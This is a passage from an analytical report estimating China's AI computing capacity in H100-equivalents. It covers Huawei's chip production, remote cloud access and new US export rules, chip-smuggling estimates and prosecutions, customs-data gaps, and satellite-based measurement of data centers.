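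Epoch AI then adds the memory it thinks smugglers brought in during 2025, enough for 150,000 chips, and goes through Huawei's other sources in the same way. Its estimate for 2026 has four parts. The H100e figures are this report's own conversions, based on each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
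| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, which Epoch AI converts to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million much more powerful chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

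The evidence for each row is quite different. Half the units are 950PRs, a figure from a press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI inferred the type of memory partly from what appears to be a photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. To estimate smuggled memory, it counted two distributors' monthly revenue above their normal level as smuggling and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls this estimate highly speculative.

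Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other memory, it would produce about 120,000 H100e in 2026, roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, which together reduce the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

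Even so, the comparison with Nvidia is robust. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's share in 2026 would be only 6%. For 2028, Epoch AI tried an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, and the share reached 11%. Large uncertainty about memory therefore matters little for judging whether Huawei is catching up, but it is a problem for estimating China's stock, because an error of a few hundred thousand H100e in Huawei's output would noticeably change the national total.

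The 910C may also perform worse in practice than ChinaTalk's count implies. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, while ChinaTalk counts it as 77% of one. At DeepSeek's figure, ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

### How domestic production makes counting harder

Counting chips through suppliers works best when the suppliers are few, foreign and obliged to publish accounts. Until recently, this method helped even with Chinese brands. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so analysts could estimate Huawei's production partly from what foreign companies had sold.

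As SMIC and CXMT replace those suppliers, fewer of the parts cross a border or appear in a foreign company's accounts. Epoch AI's forecasts already depend on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, and on a guess that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, with the rest going to Huawei's Chinese competitors. An error in either would make the chip count wrong.

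Analysts can also look at the machines the factories buy. Besi, a Dutch company that makes equipment for joining dies together, publishes its revenue from China every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This suggests Chinese packaging plants are expanding, but analysts can't calculate the number of chips from it, because the same machines can package many kinds of product at very different yields. EV Group, another important supplier, is private and publishes no accounts. Chinese equipment makers are also developing substitutes, which would remove this evidence too.

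### Chips rented abroad

Remote access has the widest interval of the four lines in absolute terms, at 1.2 million H100e, although the smuggling line's interval is wider relative to its median. The chips are fairly easy to count because Nvidia sold them openly and a cloud company owns them, but outsiders don't have the list of customers. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't show who the customers are because, as Epoch AI points out, most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

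ChinaTalk estimated the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst has chosen, adds the values, and repeats this many times to show the spread of totals. The inputs included ranges for the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. ChinaTalk had confirmed chip counts for a few sites, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. Public information doesn't determine how large that multiplier should be, so the true interval may be wider than ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

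Sources also disagree about how useful this compute is. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use it for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays. A commenter on the article disagreed, and the objection seems right, because the heavy exchange of data during training happens inside the data center. A developer in Beijing only has to send in the training data and collect the result. The commenter suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

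Records are lacking mainly because American export controls did not cover the sale of computing time through the cloud. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this policy to a January 2009 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, which confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, and the provider needed no license that would have left a record.

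A customer-identification rule would fill part of this gap. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed one that would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, as banks do, and ChinaTalk recommends that the government adopt it. If providers also had to report how much computing power each customer rents, officials could replace much of the simulation by adding up the reported amounts. They would still need information from cloud companies based outside the United States, particularly the smaller ones in Southeast Asia that specialize in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk suggests requiring Nvidia to report who uses the chips it sells to these companies.

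The United States has since chosen a different approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers. Data centers that already serve such companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

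The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to the total compute a data center provides to these companies, and operators must add up sites that they link into one system. Keeping a million H100e below the limit would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centers. If operators comply, license applications should therefore reveal most of the compute in ChinaTalk's remote line.

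Chinese customers can stay out of those records in several ways. The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, which matters a lot for a company like ByteDance, whose main business depends on them. A customer can also hide its Chinese ownership behind a company registered elsewhere. Finally, the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which gives a careless supplier some protection. However, the rule does cover chips that an operator later switches to serving Chinese customers.

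BIS added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so even exempt sales should leave a record. These records could make the government's estimate much better than ChinaTalk's. Export license applications are normally confidential, though, so the public may learn little from the records and be unable to check the estimate.

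### The count in late 2026

ChinaTalk did not include Nvidia's H200 because the orders were still pending in April. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so each one adds roughly 1 H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. In December 2025, McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Those sales alone would have more than doubled the stock in ChinaTalk's count.

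China received far fewer chips than Washington approved. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

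Another 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong because Beijing has not yet allowed them into the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more compute than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each in that quarter, $2.4 billion would work out to $24,000 per chip, a believable price. Spread over 600,000 chips, it would be $4,000 each, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's newer B300. Either the reported number is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of the stockpile's value in other quarters or has not yet recorded it.

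A rough update adds up to 100,000 H200s to legal imports and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output to domestic production.

| Line (H100e) | April 2026 count | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Up to 560,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | About 1,780,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 452,000 (not updated) |
| Total in mainland China | 1.8 million | About 2.8 million |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Not counted | 600,000 |
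| Remote access | 1,026,000 | No new estimate |

The new mainland total happens to match ChinaTalk's April figure, but ChinaTalk's figure includes remote access and the new total does not. The new total is more likely too low than too high, because it omits the chips that smugglers and the nine smaller Chinese designers added during 2026. However, some of Huawei's chips may not be in use yet, and the Huawei figure has all the weaknesses of the memory model.

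The April figure for remote access may also be out of date. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new American rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. At $40,000 per chip and 2.5 H100e each, $44 billion would buy about 2.75 million H100e. Much of the money would go to networking and other equipment, and some of the lost sales would be unrelated to China. But even half that amount would exceed ChinaTalk's total estimate for remote access, which suggests that Chinese demand abroad was growing quickly before the rules changed.

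On these figures, the stock of AI compute in mainland China grew by about half during 2026. The mainland's share of the world total still fell, from about 9% to less than 7%, because Nvidia alone was on course to ship more compute that year than all the leading designers had sold in all previous years. Chinese-made chips rose from half of the mainland total to nearly two-thirds, while legal imports, which analysts can count best, shrank to a fifth of it.

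## Estimating smuggled chips from export-control evidence

The smuggling figure in ChinaTalk's count is very uncertain because nobody publishes accounts of these sales. Analysts have to infer them from criminal charges, inspections of buyers' warehouses, customs records, and dealers in China who advertise online or talk to reporters.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a typical case reconstructed by the news site The Information. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a website and email address, to hide the buyer's nationality. The broker also rented space in a local data center, where Nvidia's staff would find the chips if they came to inspect them. Some weeks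 later the chips left for China. Other smugglers falsely label their shipments as tea or toys.

### Indictments, audits and end-use checks

The largest known case involves an American server maker that prosecutors do not name but news reports identify as Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents listed that company as the final user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

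Prosecutors give a date and a value for only a fifth of this trade, at least $510 million worth of servers that they say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that most of the company's other orders also ended up there, arguing that it had no capacity to store or use so many machines. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The case also shows how little an inspection can prove. When the manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled it with non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded the broker and an associate loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have missed the fraud, but would have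 found it immediately by switching on a few servers.

In an end-use check, a Commerce Department official visits the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. BIS, which is part of the department, has few people to do this. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, with a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what it can investigate inside China. Its budget for enforcing every export rule it administers was $55 million in 2024. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly spent 45 times that amount on servers. With so few inspectors, BIS may have found no smuggling in some countries because it has hardly looked there.

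Journalists uncovered the second-largest case by comparing two counts. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, takes these figures from press reports and treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. A gap like this is weaker evidence than an indictment because the chips could have been in storage, at a site Nvidia had not visited, or with a legitimate buyer.

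### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI collected every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that chips had been diverted from the legal supply chain to China, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 29,000 | About 28,000 |
| Total, as published | 157,000 | 282,000 |

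Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the compute, partly because most of their chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model worth about 2.5 H100e each. Some of the small cases have firmer evidence. For example, the 1,776 H100s in the case of the company Hao Global reached China, according to a plea deal.

Epoch AI makes two adjustments to turn these allegations into an estimate of all smuggling. It first lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and for Megaspeed, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80%. Finally, it raises the total by dividing it by the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that journalists and investigators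 have discovered. If they have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they found.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25%, with a 90% interval of 10–80%, though a note to the same article gives the upper end as 60%. No one has measured this rate for chips. Estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced Epoch AI's choice. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable for large, long-running schemes like the one at Supermicro, but weaker for a dealer who moves a few dozen chips and then disappears.

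Since each of these inputs is a range, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as ChinaTalk did for remote access. Suppose one round draws $1.9 billion for Supermicro, 20,000 chips for Megaspeed, 85% for accuracy and 18% for detection. The three rows of the table then add up to about 180,000 H100e, which falls to 153,000 after the accuracy discount. Dividing by 18% gives a total of about 850,000. The next round might draw a detection rate of 45% and produce a total near 300,000. After many thousands of rounds, the middle result is the median, and the range that leaves out the highest 5% and the lowest 5% is the 90% interval. The simulation shows what the analyst's assumptions imply when they are all uncertain at once, but it adds no information about smuggling.

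Holding everything else at a middle value isolates the effect of the detection rate. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, then taking 80% of the sum, gives about 150,000 H100e.

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

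Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is almost the same as the range in the table, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from a number that Epoch AI borrowed from other kinds of crime. The discounts also matter, because skipping them and dividing the published 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's median.

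Applying one detection rate to every case is also a simplification, since a scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people, paperwork and warehouses than a small one and is probably easier to detect. If investigators had found half of the compute in very large schemes but only a tenth in small ones, the total would be about 480,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's median, but small schemes would account for nearly half of it, and an analyst would learn little about them from another indictment of a large scheme.

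### Counting dealers in China

Epoch AI's other estimate starts with the dealers who sell restricted chips in China. Reporters can find some of them because selling the chips is not illegal there and dealers need customers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

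The estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors (a 90% interval) and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor (a 95% interval). The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. A few very large dealers can also raise the total a lot, so the possible results extend much further above the median than below it.

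Epoch AI assumes that part of the variation in vendors' sales affects the whole market and part affects each vendor separately. If the simulation drew a separate sales volume for each of 75 vendors, high and low draws would mostly cancel out and the total would look far too certain. Using one average volume for all of them would make the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI then scales up the result to include chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips.

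For 2025 the vendor range is wider, 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts. Epoch AI also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US had banned the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in smuggled chips was sold in those months, including about $400 million through one company, Gate of the Era.

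Grunewald and Fist also tried to check the market's size by searching three Chinese websites, where they found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and chip listings about 400. If every listing matched these averages, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips as of December 2024. The agreement with the vendor calculation is weaker evidence than it appears, because only some sellers gave a figure, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same goods. The total also counts stock on one date rather than a year's sales.

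The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their draws. It gives the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This median is closer to the resale figure even though the diversion model has more weight, because both models have a long tail of very high results and averaging their draws pulls the median toward that tail. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. That would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but they probably aren't fully independent. For example, Supermicro's products came up repeatedly in the Financial Times's reporting on the resale market, so both models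 may be based partly on the same chips. The low end of 290,000 may therefore be too high, especially since the diversion model by itself goes down to 180,000. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which is a stronger claim than its own interval supports.

### Three estimates and their shared evidence

CNAS covered only 2024. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for that year and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI modeled both years and compares the estimates below in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

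| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's numbers in this table don't quite add up because ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, which equal only 0.3 H100e each. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total for both years would be about 415,000.

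Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its compute estimate is 54% higher because it believes about half of that year's chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The evidence favors Epoch AI's view. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and most widely available model, and Epoch AI reads the Supermicro indictment as confirming that B200s were going to China from April 2025.

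The three estimates roughly agree, but they share sources. All of them rely on CNAS's work on the 2024 market, which drew on press investigations of a few dozen dealers. Epoch AI reused CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and the volume per vendor, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 result unchanged. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. All three totals would be too high if the reporters talked mainly to dealers who exaggerated their sales, and could be too low if the reporters missed sales that never go through dealers.

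Each estimate has also changed substantially when new evidence appeared. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for the same year was eleven times that. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound, and the median rose 30% to 312,000.

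A model meant to cover undiscovered smuggling should already allow for a scheme of that size, so finding one should not move the median so much. Raising the lower bound makes sense if the old range included totals smaller than the scheme itself. But the jump in the median suggests that ChinaTalk's estimate relied too heavily on the cases then known, and the next large indictment could have the same effect. Using Epoch AI's 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 would add about 200,000 H100e to the mainland total.

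### Comparing two countries' trade records

Customs data can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutions or news reports. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. A smuggler in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide the contents or the destination, but the importer in China has much less reason to lie because the sale is legal there. Smuggling should therefore show up as Chinese imports with no matching Malaysian exports.

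Epoch AI found such a pattern in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. If Chinese importers declared the black-market price, which can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, it would buy 90,000 to 120,000. Either figure would be a substantial part of Epoch AI's estimate for total smuggling, but adding it to that estimate could count some chips twice, because the cases already counted may include chips that passed through Malaysia.

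Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in an analysis of Chinese trade data that exporters often report the value of goods at the port of departure, while importers include freight and insurance. The difference is usually small and cannot explain a gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Trade through Hong Kong can create a larger difference, since the country of departure may record Hong Kong as the destination while the final buyer records the original source. Officials in the two countries may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports.

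Even if the gap is real, some of the servers could have contained H20s from before the ban, or no AI chips at all. The gap is large enough that smuggling is a good explanation for much of it, but an analyst would need shipment-level records, with descriptions and serial numbers, to say how much.

A surge in shipments to a transit country is even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reported a 366% rise in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia in the spring of 2025. Some of that hardware may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building large data centers, and buyers may have ordered early because they expected an American rule to restrict purchases from mid-May. A rise in imports is evidence of diversion only if someone also checks how much of the hardware stays in the country.

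### New cases since April 2026

In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened a shipment in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with AI chips, which the paperwork described as ordinary computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 576 chips, or less than a thousandth of the compute Epoch AI thinks smugglers have moved. The false description matters more than the quantity because descriptions like it would keep servers out of Malaysia's export figures.

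In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported finding diverted chips in six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

Megaspeed has attracted the most attention since Epoch AI published its estimate. Nvidia said that it had stopped doing business with the company in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later imports that Bloomberg found. A manufacturer can refuse to deal with a buyer and still lose track of chips sold through intermediaries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive American goods, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the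 centre of the Nvidia scandal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. In his prepared statement, published by CBS News as *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to anyone who diverted them. Both can be true because Nvidia often sells through server makers and several layers of distributors. Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to prove where their chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

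Five days later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, for conspiring with the two Supermicro defendants to send servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, says this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. A trial may not test much of the evidence soon. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao and the Taiwan manager are at large, and only the Supermicro co-founder is awaiting trial.

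According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools, the broker in the original indictment pleaded guilty in October. Part of the alleged conspiracy therefore no longer depends on accusation alone. The report also describes prosecutors' allegation that the co-founder asked the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company because Megaspeed could not pass the manufacturer's compliance process.

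The new charges are relevant to Epoch AI's model because they make it more plausible that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. In the simple calculation above, counting all 50,000 instead of half would raise the total from 610,000 to about 780,000 H100e, and counting none would lower it to about 430,000. However, the charges concern servers that other companies ordered for Megaspeed and its customers, while the 50,000 figure comes from Megaspeed's own import records.

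Epoch AI had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer in the first indictment appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. The table of cases double-counts any servers that passed between the two companies, and it omits the Japanese order if that was a separate channel. Investigators could check for both errors by comparing the serial numbers of the servers in the indictment with Megaspeed's import records and Nvidia's catalog of its sites.

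## Measuring data centers from satellite images

Smuggled chips leave few reliable records, but they still need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. A large data center removes that heat with rows of cooling equipment, mostly outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst who measures that equipment can estimate how much power a site can use and then how many chips it could hold, whether the owner imported them legally, smuggled them or bought them from Huawei.

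Epoch AI publishes its procedure and results. Its public database of AI data centers began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). About a year later, it covered 96 sites in several countries.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Most searches begin with a written lead. Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. If a lead names only a town or county, Epoch's researchers look through free images of the area for freshly cleared land and large new buildings, then buy sharper images. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way after reading in The New York Times that the company had data centers there. They confirmed the site was Amazon's by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

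From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features: cooling units, backup diesel generators and a substation. The cooling units look like boxes with fans on top and stand around the building or on its roof. The generators look like boxes without fans and stand in neat rows beside the building. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open slab covered with electrical equipment, but Chinese operators often put theirs inside a building, with only the cables visible.

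An analyst can tell a warehouse from a data center by the trucks and loading areas along its edges, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide for analysts from the Federation of American Scientists. Recognizing a site's main features requires images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground or less, and the small fans on some cooling units show up clearly only below 30 centimeters. Commercial providers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer for images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which are far too coarse for counting fans, but the satellites pass often enough to show when a builder cleared the land or put on a roof.

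The Federation is more doubtful than Epoch AI about using images to discover sites. It warns that the buildings may be too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where to look. Epoch AI's examples mostly support this warning, because the searches started from a news report or a known site nearby.

### Dating the construction

Satellite images show construction best, since it changes large areas of ground in a known order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and power equipment. The Federation notes that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of server racks the builder has planned.

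Its main example is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images confirmed the ground-breaking. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna had also postponed the first phase's completion to December 2026, so an analyst who relied on the original announcement would have added 100 megawatts to the country's total more than a year too early.

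### From cooling units to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained the focus on cooling in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Researchers often have little direct information about a site's power, but they can estimate it from the cooling and then use it to estimate both compute and cost. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

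To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans and the area the unit covers. It uses separate models for different kinds of equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, 24 on each unit at OpenAI's site in Abilene. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans.

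The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lights also produce heat, so the cooling capacity has to be somewhat greater than the IT power. A further step gives the site's total demand for electricity:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

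One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. According to a permit for the site, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1 for illustration, the building's IT power would be about 191 megawatts and its total facility power about 230.

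### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from the IT power:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one chip alone. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 and calculates server overhead for Nvidia's chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74. With that combined factor, a 100-megawatt site full of 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 of them.

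The formula works only if the analyst knows which chips are inside, and no image can show that. Unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that chip type, chip quantity and power use are all hard to extract from images. The cooling model has since removed much of the difficulty with power use, but it does not help identify chip type.

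### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers that Epoch AI has found in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how Epoch AI made these estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

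The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North Zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as typical servers in the same space, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North Zone. The other two zones have four buildings that appear complete and have dense cooling.

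| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power the four buildings could support | 286 MW | Cooling model |
| Share of racks in use | 76% | Reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area |
| IT power after allowing for empty racks | About 217 MW | 286 × 0.76 |
| The same for the three operating buildings | 170 MW | Leaves out one building with no signs of operation |
| IT power per chip | About 1.5 kW | 170 MW ÷ 113,000 chips |
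| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's sales four months before each building opened |
| Compute per 910C | 0.76 H100e | Huawei's disclosures |
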